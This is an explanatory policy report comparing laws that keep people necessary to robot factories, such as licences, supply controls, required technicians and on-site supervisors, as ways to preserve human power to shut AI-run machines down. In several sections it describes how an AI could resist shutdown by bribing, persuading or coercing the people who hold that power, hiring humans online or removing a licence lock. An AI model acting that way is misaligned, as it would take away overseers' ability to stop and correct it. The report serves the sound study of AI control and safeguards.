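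Oregon's repeal of its ban on self-service gas was a compromise that passed 47 to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate. Stations in the 16 more populous counties may use up to half their pumps for self-service and must charge the same price at every pump, according to TurnTo23's *All of Oregon can now pump their own gas*. New Jersey has kept its ban since 1949, which the Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) calls odd. A required human role can evidently last for decades when it costs the public little.

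These prices are a better guide to the early years of a dependency-based rule than to later years, because a fuel station gains from self-service only once, when it stops paying attendants, while a robot factory that could operate without technicians might gain again each time its fleet doubled.

### California's driverless trucks

A truck that must carry a human operator needs an hour of human work for every hour on the road, so automating the driving saves the owner little in wages. The truck also has to stop when the operator's shift ends unless someone else takes over. California lawmakers have debated such a requirement since 2023.

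California already banned testing of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds when its legislature passed AB 316 in 2023. The bill would have required human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years, even if regulators lifted the ban. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored it, and highway safety advocates supported it. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, Fortune (2023) reported. Opponents said the bill would stifle innovation, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill limiting autonomous trucks*.

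Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, in 2024. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to prohibit them. A narrower bill, AB 33, would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. It stalled in September 2025, when a senator had it moved to the inactive file (LegiScan, *CA AB33*, 2025).

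California's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. Under the rules in the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to use them commercially. At 50 miles an hour, the first phase takes 10,000 hours, or five to six years of one driver's working time. That is a small cost for a truck manufacturer, and it ends once the manufacturer has shown that the trucks can drive themselves. A requirement meant to keep people in control would have to continue after that point, when it would become expensive.

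The Teamsters sued on August 5, calling the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). They argue that the department failed to study and publish the economic impact as the law requires (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Days later, the companies Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits. By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). The rules may not last, since leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

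In three years of argument, people have forecast lost jobs and warned of lost growth, but no one has measured what a permanent human operator would cost. AB 2286 would have required the department to report on how heavy autonomous vehicles affect safety and employment, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis show how far the human share of the work can fall when no law fixes it. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. This is close to the example factory's one technician for every 50 robots. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. The figures do not include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

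Other companies have used more remote staff per vehicle than Waymo. China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress. They have since loosened the rule, and in early 2025 the Chinese company Pony.ai said it had reached one operator per 20 vehicles and was aiming for one per 30. At the old Chinese ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 assistants on duty instead of 70. Staffing those positions around the clock with 40-hour weeks would take about 4,200 full-time jobs instead of about 300. If a law had fixed the ratio when the technology was new, complying with it would now cost many times more than the staffing Waymo chose.

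It is harder to tell how much Waymo still depends on its remote assistants, who answer questions from the cars and give advice that the cars can reject. For the investigation *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Several explained that cars are often designed to pull over and wait if they can't reach an assistant in time. Without knowing how often cars need help, nobody outside the companies can calculate how quickly a fleet would halt if the assistants stopped answering. A law that required human input would have to make companies report how often their cars receive it.

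The investigation also found that half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas. An owner could likewise fill a required human role for less money by hiring in countries with lower wages, unless the law forbade it. People the legislature does not govern would then have the power to withhold that work.

### Lost output and lost innovation

Lost output includes goods that cost more, or that nobody makes, because people have to do work that machines could do. Melo's price study measures part of this loss. A rule can also prevent innovation by leaving no market for new products and methods. As a small example, Johnson and Romeo found that the self-service bans at petrol stations slowed the spread of convenience stores. A comparison of petrol prices would miss this effect on how the business developed.

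Jones and Tonetti's 87% figure also leaves out lost innovation, because they assume machines would have improved just as fast if firms had automated no new tasks. They drop this assumption in their model of the future, where automation helps people produce ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, so a rule that slows either one also slows the other.

Capability-based rules probably do more harm to innovation at first. If robots that combine mobility, dexterity and onboard computing are illegal, engineers cannot sell them or learn from customers' experience with them. Companies may also put their effort into satisfying the rule, as Nvidia did when it redesigned chips to stay below export thresholds. A maintenance rule lets engineers improve production robots and gives them a reason to make robots that break less often, but it removes most of the market for machines that do repairs.

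All of this is inference, because nobody has measured either kind of loss for a rule meant to keep robot factories under human control. The models are also incomplete: *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, includes several bottlenecks but not regulations that stop firms from automating certain occupations. Its developers hoped to add such rules in a later version.

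### Competition from abroad

The most common economic objection to limits on robots is that other countries will not adopt them. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose such limits but share some of this concern. They conclude that "few—if any" broad restrictions on combinations of robotic capabilities would not endanger competitiveness, though they do not estimate the size of the loss. They also point out that many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and that dependence on Chinese robots would expose the United States to espionage and sabotage. American limits that helped Chinese manufacturers take over the market could therefore increase one of the dangers RAND wants to reduce.

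The industry objects partly to how governments choose their rules. *Industrial Humanoid Policy*, by the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, warns of "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity". But it also accepts that companies must take responsibility for the people their robots affect, and makes six recommendations for a healthy regulatory environment.

A dependency-based rule would put less pressure on companies to leave at first and more later. Suppose two countries each have a million robots. In one, the fleet doubles every year. The other requires a technician for every 50 robots and can train enough people to increase the number of technicians by 20% a year. After five years, the first country has 32 million robots and the second has about 2.5 million. Owners in the second country would have a strong reason to build their next factory in the first.

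California's truck ban offers some evidence that companies move. Popa reports that the ban kept Aurora and Kodiak from testing in their home state for years, and in 2024 Heavy Duty Trucking described Texas as a hotbed of autonomous-truck development. The ban seems to have affected where companies developed the trucks more than whether they developed them, though Texas may have attracted them for other reasons. Kodiak began work in California soon after the state allowed it, because trucks that carry produce from Fresno have to use Californian roads. But a factory can supply the same customers from another country. A legislature could ban imports from factories that break its rule, but it would need some way to inspect those factories.

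An international agreement would deal with the problem more directly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that exporting countries can maintain a common rule for years, but also that they may exempt an important customer, as they did India. An agreement on robots would have to include China to be of much use. It would also become harder to maintain as automation improved, because a country could gain more by leaving.

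Governments could also limit the cost by applying the rule only to critical facilities, such as chip factories, power plants and factories that make robots. If these had a tenth of the 1,024,000 robots in the earlier calculation, they would need 2,048 technicians instead of 20,480. RAND favours this kind of targeting for its capability limits. Vermeer and colleagues add that early action is cheaper, because manufacturers can change their designs and standards easily while the industry is young.

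Some supporters of human control would see slower growth as at least partly a benefit. Yamakawa, for example, saw delay as a way to preserve people's bargaining power. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a law that kept one essential task for people everywhere would prevent the growth explosion. People who fear that robot industry will grow faster than anyone can govern it would welcome that, but they would also have to accept a long delay in the goods and medicines that faster growth could bring.

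Slower growth would not reduce every danger. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its risks sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by damaging a single link. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to hack the financial system, long before machines could run a factory alone. Limiting the number of robots per technician would not prevent such an attack.

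## Which rules leave people able to shut the machines down

People who accept higher prices or slower growth under one of these rules do so to keep the power to stop the machines, and some rules provide much more of that power than others. In the example factory, an expiring licence would let people stop all production within a week, but only while the lock on the robots works. Refusing repairs would take years to stop production. A capability limit would not stop it at all, though it could reduce the harm the machines do while they run.

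### Emerson's theory of power

The American sociologist Richard Emerson explained power as the result of dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. If B needs something from A, then A has power over B. In his notation,

P_ab = D_ba,

where P_ab is the power of A over B and D_ba is the dependence of B on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide or withhold. It shrinks as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for the cost of the alternatives.

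Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with. If a third child moves in and befriends only one of them, the one with the new friend needs the other less and slowly starts to dominate their games. If the owner of the example factory bought a repair robot, the technicians would be in the position of the child left out. They would be as skilled as before, but the factory would depend on them less.

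Dependence is usually mutual. The technicians need their wages, and the public may need what the factory makes. Emerson defined A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A (P_ab − P_ba). When the two are equal, neither side has an advantage, but each may still have considerable control over the other. Emerson left it to experiments to determine how wants and alternatives combine, so his theory can help compare two rules but not score either one.

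He also described four ways in which the more dependent side can reduce the other's advantage. An owner who depended on the technicians could try all of them:

- need less of what they provide, by building robots that rarely break
- get it elsewhere, by buying repair machines or hiring other people
- make the technicians value the job more, with bonuses or status
- leave them with fewer alternatives, by agreeing with other owners not to hire them

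A ban on robots servicing robots blocks only part of the second method. Unless the law covers the other methods too, the owner can obey the ban and still weaken the technicians' position.

Emerson based his theory mainly on research into small groups of people, so applying it to an AI-run factory is an inference. The inference requires only that the factory depends on something to keep running, not that the AI has feelings.

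Mohseni reaches a similar result mathematically, and separates leverage that comes from dependence from leverage that comes from the ability to impose losses. In his model, 1 − θ is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help. He adds γ, the loss people can inflict if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human help. A bargain that the AI prefers to conflict, and that leaves people better off than before AI, is possible if

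max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need 30% of all resources to sustain their institutions and be as well off as before. If the AI could keep 90% of its output without them (θ = 0.9), it would lose only 10%, so people must also be able to inflict a loss (γ) of more than 20%. Repairs and supplies count towards 1 − θ, while a licence lock or a main switch counts towards γ because the machines don't need it to work.

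Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI becomes more capable, because the same damage would be a smaller fraction of a larger output. A lock that stops all production would avoid this problem, since the fraction lost would be the same however large the output. But the lock would have to keep working against a more capable AI.

### Five questions to ask about a rule

Emerson's theory does not include time, which matters a great deal in a shutdown. A factory that cannot run without a fluid may still run for 90 days on its stock. Anyone assessing a rule should therefore ask how soon the machines would stop after people withdrew an input, and whether the factory could replace it before then. These were two of the three conditions for controlling a supply, and they also apply to labour and permission.

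The formula for shared keys also gives the number of people who must refuse together to leave a factory short of an input. If n people can provide the input and the factory needs only k of them, n − k + 1 must refuse. The example factory employs 20 technicians. If each has time for 90 repairs a year, as in the earlier cost calculation, three can handle all 200 breakdowns, so at least 18 must refuse before the factory loses any output. If 19 refuse, the remaining technician can keep about 450 robots running indefinitely.

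It also matters whether the technicians would refuse. Suppose each of the 20 independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that at least 18 refuse is about 68%, and the chance that all 20 do is only 12%. In reality workers influence one another, so a union might do much better and a frightened workforce much worse. Emerson saw coalitions as one of the main ways for weak individuals to gain power, and the 2024 port strike was a successful one. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups that haven't formed a coalition, competition leaves each group with only what it would have had if bargaining had failed, however much the AI needs the input.

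Finally, shutting the machines down could harm the public. If hospitals rely on the factory's products, the government may be unwilling to stop it even if the technicians, fluid suppliers and licence-holders are all ready to refuse to cooperate.

### The example factory under each rule

The table applies the five questions to the factory. The times come from earlier calculations, while the answers about whether people would refuse are judgements that nobody has tested on a robot factory.

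| | Capability limit | Required maintenance | Controlled supply | Required presence | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How soon do the machines stop?** | They keep running | Half still work after about 3.1 years | After 90 days, or 7 if the law limits the stock to a week | Within a minute if the supervisor uses the main switch; otherwise they keep running | Within 7 days |
| **Can the factory replace the input?** | There is no input to withhold | Yes, with repair robots or new technicians | Only with a substitute fluid or another supplier | Yes, with a new supervisor the same day | No, but someone could remove the lock |
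| **How many people must refuse?** | None | At least 18 of the 20 technicians | Those who control the only fluid plant | The supervisor on duty | One of the two licence-holders, if both must sign |
| **Would they?** | They don't have to | Doubtful, because they must hold out for years | More likely if the plant has no stake in the factory | Uncertain, because one employee must defy the owner | Likely if the owner does not employ them |
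| **What does stopping cost the public?** | Nothing, because production continues | Little at first, then more each year | All the output, but with 90 days' warning | All the output at once | All the output within a week |
| **Power to stop the factory** | None | Weak | Strong until someone finds a substitute | Strong with a working switch, otherwise weak | Strong while the lock works |

The licence does best on speed and numbers. If both holders must sign and each has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous renewal, the chance that at least one refuses is 99%. If one signature were enough, both would have to refuse, and the chance would fall to 81%. The law can set the number of holders and how many must sign, whereas the number of people able to repair a robot depends on how many have learned to do it.

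A licence also makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse. If people stop the factory and then decide it was safe, they can renew the licence and the robots can start again the same day. By contrast, after three years without repair, 488 robots would be broken, and all 20 technicians working full-time would need more than three months to fix them. People should therefore be more willing to use a licence when they are unsure whether the factory is dangerous.

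Maintenance does badly in the table partly because the factory has far more technicians than it needs. Reserving the repair of shared equipment for a few specialists would help, but if they refused to work, the factory would probably still take months to stop, which is of little use in an emergency. The advantage of withholding maintenance is that a worn-out charging system can't be restored just by removing a lock.

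People can also shut the factory down by withholding a supply it physically needs. If they still control the fluid plant and no substitute exists, they can stop all 1,000 robots, even if an AI has taken control of every computer in the factory.

If the limit in the first column prevented robots from repairing one another, the technicians would have the power shown in the second column, even if no law required human repair. A limit on lifting strength would not prevent robots from repairing one another.

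### Workers whom an AI could pay, persuade or coerce

All the dependency-based rules assume that people who can refuse are free to do so and want to. An AI could try to take away that freedom or change what those people want.

Payment is the simplest method. Three technicians can keep the whole factory running, so the owner does not have to satisfy all 20. If each earns $100,000 a year, the owner could offer three of them five times as much and spend $1.5 million, less than the current wage bill of $2 million. An AI that had taken control of the company's accounts could do the same.

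AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, already hire people for physical work through RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks. An agent can search for workers, hire them and hold the payment in escrow through a software interface. The paper's main concern is crime. People who needed an accomplice for a physical task used to have to find one through personal contacts, encrypted messages or hidden forums, which limited how many they could recruit.

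The jobs so far are mostly harmless. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Y Combinator, which has invested in RentAHuman, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the site's live experiments. The figures suggest that an AI would have little trouble finding people to ask for help, though someone who signs up to count pigeons may not be able to repair a robot or willing to help an AI that the authorities are trying to stop.

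The factory might not need skilled replacements either. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to do. Lee thinks that, if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do. He hopes people would not accept it. If he is right about the timing, a refusal to work by skilled technicians could become ineffective well before repair robots exist, because almost anyone could replace them. A law that let only licensed technicians do repairs would make this illegal, but someone would still have to notice and stop it.

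The AI could prevent a shutdown through persuasion, without breaking any rule. It might convince the licence-holders that a shutdown would kill patients, or that the evidence of danger was fake. It might also have months of friendly contact with them before it needed their help. Emerson described a slower change, in which people under someone else's power alter their own values so that obeying hurts less. He called this "cost reduction" and pointed out that it leaves the imbalance of power in place. Technicians who first took orders from an AI for the money might come to believe the orders were right.

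An AI could use coercion to reverse the dependence. If it controlled the technicians' food, bank accounts or physical safety, they would need it more urgently than it needed them. Cotra's warning that AI might take over while still relying on people for physical tasks therefore fits Emerson's theory, because people's dependence on the AI could give it more power than its dependence gave them. For this reason, Planned Obsolescence advises against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before introducing controls on AI. It also suggests that an AI might get people to secretly build the infrastructure it needed.

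Mohseni's model includes a milder version of the same problem. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people either what they would have if bargaining failed or just enough to keep them working, whichever leaves them better off, even if it depends on them completely. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as before AI, but 10% is enough to keep them working and leaves them better off than if bargaining failed. They would then get 10%.

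These objections affect the rules differently. To keep the factory running, an AI must win over three of 20 technicians under one rule, but both licence-holders under the other. A government can afford to protect so few licence-holders, pay them well and have them work far from the factory. Protecting every technician in the country would be much harder. But an AI would know exactly which licence-holders to target, and could study two people closely.

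### How many people an AI-run economy would need

The same calculation applies to a whole economy. If an AI needs only a small share of the people who could do its work, a refusal succeeds only if almost all of them join it.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many people an AI would still need once robots did most physical work. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly everything and thousands of people doing odd jobs, such as picking things up and putting them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the exact figure.

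Lee mainly argues that the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. People mine ore, cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Even if a robot did 99% of each job, somebody would have to be there for the rest. If an AI needed a mineral from Chile, it would need a person at the mine there. Lee adds that an AI that could manage with a thousand people could probably manage with none, because it could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week.

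Part of the disagreement may be about what the economy has to produce. Cotra counts the people needed to keep AI systems, chips and power plants going, while Lee considers a modern civilisation with many products, each made from many inputs. An AI that did not care about feeding or entertaining people could shut down a large part of that economy, which would favour a lower estimate of the number of people needed. But chips and power plants also rely on long supply chains, so it is uncertain how much the AI could shut down.

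The number of workers an AI needs greatly affects how much leverage people have over it. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could be enough for a takeover. If one person in 1,000 worldwide were willing to work for an AI that everyone else was trying to stop, it would have about 8 million workers, far more than Cotra's thousands but fewer than Lee's tens of millions. RentAHuman's 539,000 registered workers would fill 10,000 jobs more than 50 times over, but less than 3% of 20 million jobs.

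Location matters as well as numbers. An AI that needed a few thousand people could gather them in a handful of guarded places. One that needed tens of millions would have to rely on people in many countries, some with governments that opposed it, and a refusal at one important mine or port could cause trouble elsewhere. A dependency-based rule therefore provides more protection if it keeps people necessary at many separate points. A million people provide less protection if their work is interchangeable, because the AI can replace those who refuse with others.

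### Survival without human maintainers

RAND's study of extinction risk supports the idea that dependence offers some protection, at least against the worst outcome. Michael Vermeer, the first author of RAND's proposals for robots, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction by the other two means.

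RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people to maintain it. In the disease scenario, most people would die before the AI had reached the last isolated communities. RAND expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

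A dependency-based rule, if it worked, would deny an AI the last of the four. A capability-based rule would make it harder for an AI to control physical systems, but neither rule would do much to stop an AI from persuading people.

The protection is weaker than it looks if Cotra is right that an economy could run on thousands of people. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. That is far too few to maintain an economy that needs tens of millions, but more than enough for one that needs thousands, if the AI could find the survivors and make them work. The AI would still have to become self-sufficient before it could kill the survivors too. Most of humanity would already be dead by then, so preventing extinction would not prevent a catastrophe.

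The threat of mutual loss also deters only an AI that understands its dependence and cares about its own survival. An AI that misjudged how long its power plants would run could start a disaster it would not survive.

### When people cannot afford to stop

Even if the workers are free and willing to refuse, the public may need the machines too much to let them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give human dependence as one reason an off switch might not be enough, since people who can stop a system may still be under strong pressure to keep it running. In Emerson's terms, the public's dependence on the factory offsets the factory's dependence on people.

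Stocks of the factory's product and other ways of making it can reduce this pressure. If a country had 60 days' supply, people could let the licence lapse and have about two months to investigate before anyone went short. With only two days' supply, the government would probably renew the licence while it investigated. A large stock of joint fluid in the factory has the opposite effect, because it makes the machines harder to stop. Keeping some older factories that people can run by hand would also reduce the pressure, though owners would have little reason to pay for them.

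*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how institutions might lose the will to stop the machines without any sudden takeover. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and wages make up about 60% of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, elections and consumer choice may continue, but much of the pressure on institutions to serve people will be gone.

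The closest historical comparison for a government that got most of its revenue from robot factories may be a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Rentier states tend to need less public support because they can pay important groups to stay loyal. A government funded by robot factories might be in a similar position. It would lose money whenever it stopped the factories, while the people asking it to do so would contribute little of its revenue.

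Kulveit and colleagues also see governments as limited by human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow a ruler. This matters for the rules in the table because the state has to send someone to enforce them when an owner ignores a supervisor's refusal or runs the factory without a licence. If the state sends robots, people's ability to stop the factory depends on their control over those robots.

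A narrow dependency-based rule, such as one that keeps 20 licensed technicians necessary in each factory, preserves the technicians' leverage but not the much broader dependence that gives ordinary citizens influence. Mohseni's calculations show a similar result. A small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else loses out much earlier unless the AI cares about them. Whether the public benefits from the group's power then depends on how the group treats the public. If the technicians answered to a president who wanted to use the factory against political opponents, their power to stop it would not help those opponents.

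Kulveit and colleagues include required human oversight and limits on AI autonomy among their proposals, but expect rules that hold AI back to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more valuable the output that a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it or lobbying against it. Companies could also use the wealth they earn from AI to change public opinion and then the law. A maintenance rule fits this pattern because it costs more as repair robots improve, which suggests that it would be weakest when people most needed it.

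*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment or political unrest interrupted that progress, people might still be doing essential work when they decided to resist. The objection is reasonable, but lawmakers can't rely on an interruption coming at the right time.

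In Mohseni's model, people who expect to have much less power later may stop the machines now, even if continuing would benefit both sides. A credible promise about future terms would remove this reason to stop, but the AI might not be able to make one, since it could break the promise once it was stronger. A dependency that everyone expected to last would reduce the pressure to shut the machines down while people still could.

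### Limits that work without a refusal

Capability limits come last because the table measures only the power to stop a factory. They have two advantages that the table leaves out, and both matter most when the other rules fail.

A capability limit works without anyone having to refuse to cooperate. A robot whose motors can't lift more than 30 kilograms still can't do so after an AI has bribed the technicians, deceived the licence-holders and taken over the company. Workers don't have to risk their jobs, and the public doesn't have to go without the factory's products. People do have to enforce the limit when manufacturers build the robots and guard against later changes, but they can do this before there is an emergency.

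The second is that a limit restricts the harm machines can do before people stop them, and stopping them may take a long time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played senior advisers to an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted a fast way to find out who was responsible. Many thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, it might have spread too widely for any effective response. They emphasised preparing beforehand, including making critical infrastructure more resilient.

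The exercise was only a discussion, and it concerned computer systems more than factories. But it suggests that the officials who would order a shutdown might spend weeks deciding what to stop. The length of a licence would then matter less than it seems to.

Suppose that hijacked machines do harm at a steady rate r, that people take t_d days to notice and decide to act, and that the machines stop t_s days later. The total harm is

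r(t_d + t_s).

If the decision takes 30 days and the licence then runs for another 7, the harm is 37r, where r is the harm per day. A 1-day licence would reduce this to 31r, or by about 16%, while a capability limit that halved the rate of harm would reduce it to 18.5r. If people could decide within a day, the shorter licence would reduce harm more than the capability limit, from 8r to 2r rather than 4r.

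The calculation also shows that a capability limit slows the harm but does not end it if nobody can stop the machines. At half the rate, the limited factory would have done as much damage after 74 days as the unlimited one did in 37, and it would still be running.

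## Rules that combine the two approaches

A law can combine a capability-based rule with a dependency-based one to offset the weaknesses of each. Such a law usually uses a capability test to define which machines it covers and a human-input condition to limit how they may run. For example, it might cover every robot that can lift more than 30 kilograms and move around by itself, and let those robots work only while a trained person is on site. The example factory could then keep the 40-kilogram robots that it would lose under a ban, and a car maker would not need a supervisor beside every fixed welding arm.

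A law that combines the two approaches fails if either part fails. An owner can redesign the machines to fall outside the capability test, or give the required person a nominal role. If the test covers 80% of the facilities that worry lawmakers, and the human role is real in 70% of those covered, the law keeps people in control of only 56% of the total.

RAND's proposals for robots also combine capability limits with human supervision, but they are a list of options, not a single law. The closest existing examples of combined rules are local rules for robots in California.

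### San Mateo County's robot permits

On August 11, 2026, the governing board of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, approved a resolution on humanoid robots in workplaces, written by board member Ray Mueller. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists permits and emergency kill switches among the new requirements. But the resolution only told county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026).

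Cartwright (2026) reported in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* that Mueller had proposed requiring a trained person on site to supervise the robots at all times. Applicants for a permit would also have to show that their robots had kill switches, no active recalls and no pattern of catastrophic failure. The kill switch would give the on-site supervisor a way to stop a robot, and the supervision requirement would keep someone near enough to press the switch.

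Requiring someone on site would also rule out some existing businesses. KQED reports that Tau Robotics hires out humanoid robots to clean homes and offices in San Francisco for $30 an hour, while human operators supervise them remotely. Under Mueller's proposal, a similar business in San Mateo County would have to send a person with the robot, and paying that person would probably use up most of the $30. The requirement would add little to a large factory's costs. If one person could supervise all 1,000 robots in the example factory, five people working 40 hours a week could cover every hour of the week.

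On September 15 the board voted 4-0 to advance an ordinance. By then the capability test no longer depended on whether a robot was humanoid, a criterion that a manufacturer could have avoided by replacing the legs with wheels. According to TechSpot, the ordinance covers robots that have rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy in places that workers or the public can enter. It applies only in unincorporated areas, the parts of the county outside its cities, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026).

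It is unclear whether the drafted ordinance still requires an on-site supervisor. TechSpot's account of the ordinance describes safety disclosures and protections for workers but mentions neither a supervisor nor a kill switch. In mid-September the board still had to give its final approval, and the ordinance would take effect 30 days after approval.

The battery test suits the county's purposes, because Mueller wants permit fees to pay for equipment to fight lithium-ion fires. He told KQED that the legislation was not meant to prohibit the robots or even put guardrails on them. The test would work badly for autonomous industry, because it could cover a small robot that vacuums an office but not a powerful one that runs on mains electricity. The example factory would probably need a permit while its 20 technicians worked among the robots. If the owner dismissed them and sealed the building,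 the robots might no longer be in a place that workers could enter, so the ordinance might stop applying once the factory no longer needed people.

The ordinance would not prevent the owner from dismissing the technicians. For each worker it replaces with robots, a business must offer another job with at least equal pay, give 60 days' notice plus severance, or pay a fee into a county retraining fund. Sixty days' pay for all 20 technicians would cost about $330,000, and the owner would then save $2 million a year.

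The paperwork could still help people who want to preserve shutdown leverage. Businesses would have to submit an economic impact assessment and a plan for the workers they displace, so the county would learn where machines were taking over human jobs. Mueller told KQED that such data is "like gold to public agencies". Cotra expects nobody to notice when a sector can first run without people, and these filings would at least show regulators where to look.

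The county may have plenty of time to improve its rules. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that robots able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. He thinks humanoids walk and do backflips well but have very poor motor skills, partly because engineers have about one year's worth of data to train them on, compared with 100,000 years' worth for large language models. But Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council said she was already seeing trials in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses.

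### San Francisco's delivery robots

San Francisco wrote a stricter combination in 2017. A company had begun testing delivery robots on the city's pavements, and Norman Yee, a member of the city's governing board, proposed banning them. SFBay's *Delivery robot regulations advance to board vote* reported that pedestrian groups supported the ban, while the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the city should not prohibit a potentially innovative technology. Yee settled for a permit requirement, and Associated Press' *Delivery robots will need permits to roam San Francisco* (2017) reported that the board approved it on December 5.

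San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* covers any motorised device that carries goods on city pavements for commercial purposes, unless a person is riding on it and physically controlling it. An inspector can check this at a glance. The definition includes a cart that someone steers by remote control, so a company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its software is not autonomous. The definition of autonomous weapons that Britain once used allowed that argument.

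Robots may not go faster than 3 miles an hour, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet. The speed limit lets the operator keep up on foot, since a robot at top speed needs about 7 seconds to cover 30 feet. At 15 miles an hour it would need less than a second and a half, and few operators could stay close for long. A factory law could similarly limit machines to a working speed that a supervisor can follow.

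The city also limits each company to testing three robots, and allows no more than nine in the whole city. This prevents companies from building a large fleet of slow robots, which a speed limit alone would allow.

A permit expires after at most 180 days unless the city extends it. The city may do so twice, by 90 days each time, so a company can test for at most 360 days on one permit. If someone appeals a permit decision, the company may not operate its robots until the appeal is over. These limits are only legal, since the code does not require robots to shut down automatically when a permit expires. Inspectors could easily find a robot that was still running, because there are only nine and each carries the company's contact details.

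The fines are small, at up to $500 a day in civil cases and up to $1,000 a day in administrative ones for each violation. Losing the permit is a much greater threat, because a company that breaks its conditions can lose it immediately and can then never get another. This would deter a company that hoped to expand in San Francisco, but not one that planned to leave.

The chief executives of three robot companies, Starship, Marble and Postmates, told the city in a letter that they welcomed regulation, but the industry was less happy with the resulting limits. AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017) reported that the limits made it hard to test the robots' basic function of delivering goods to customers. Bob Doyle of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, compared them to the early motoring laws that required someone to walk in front of each car with a red flag.

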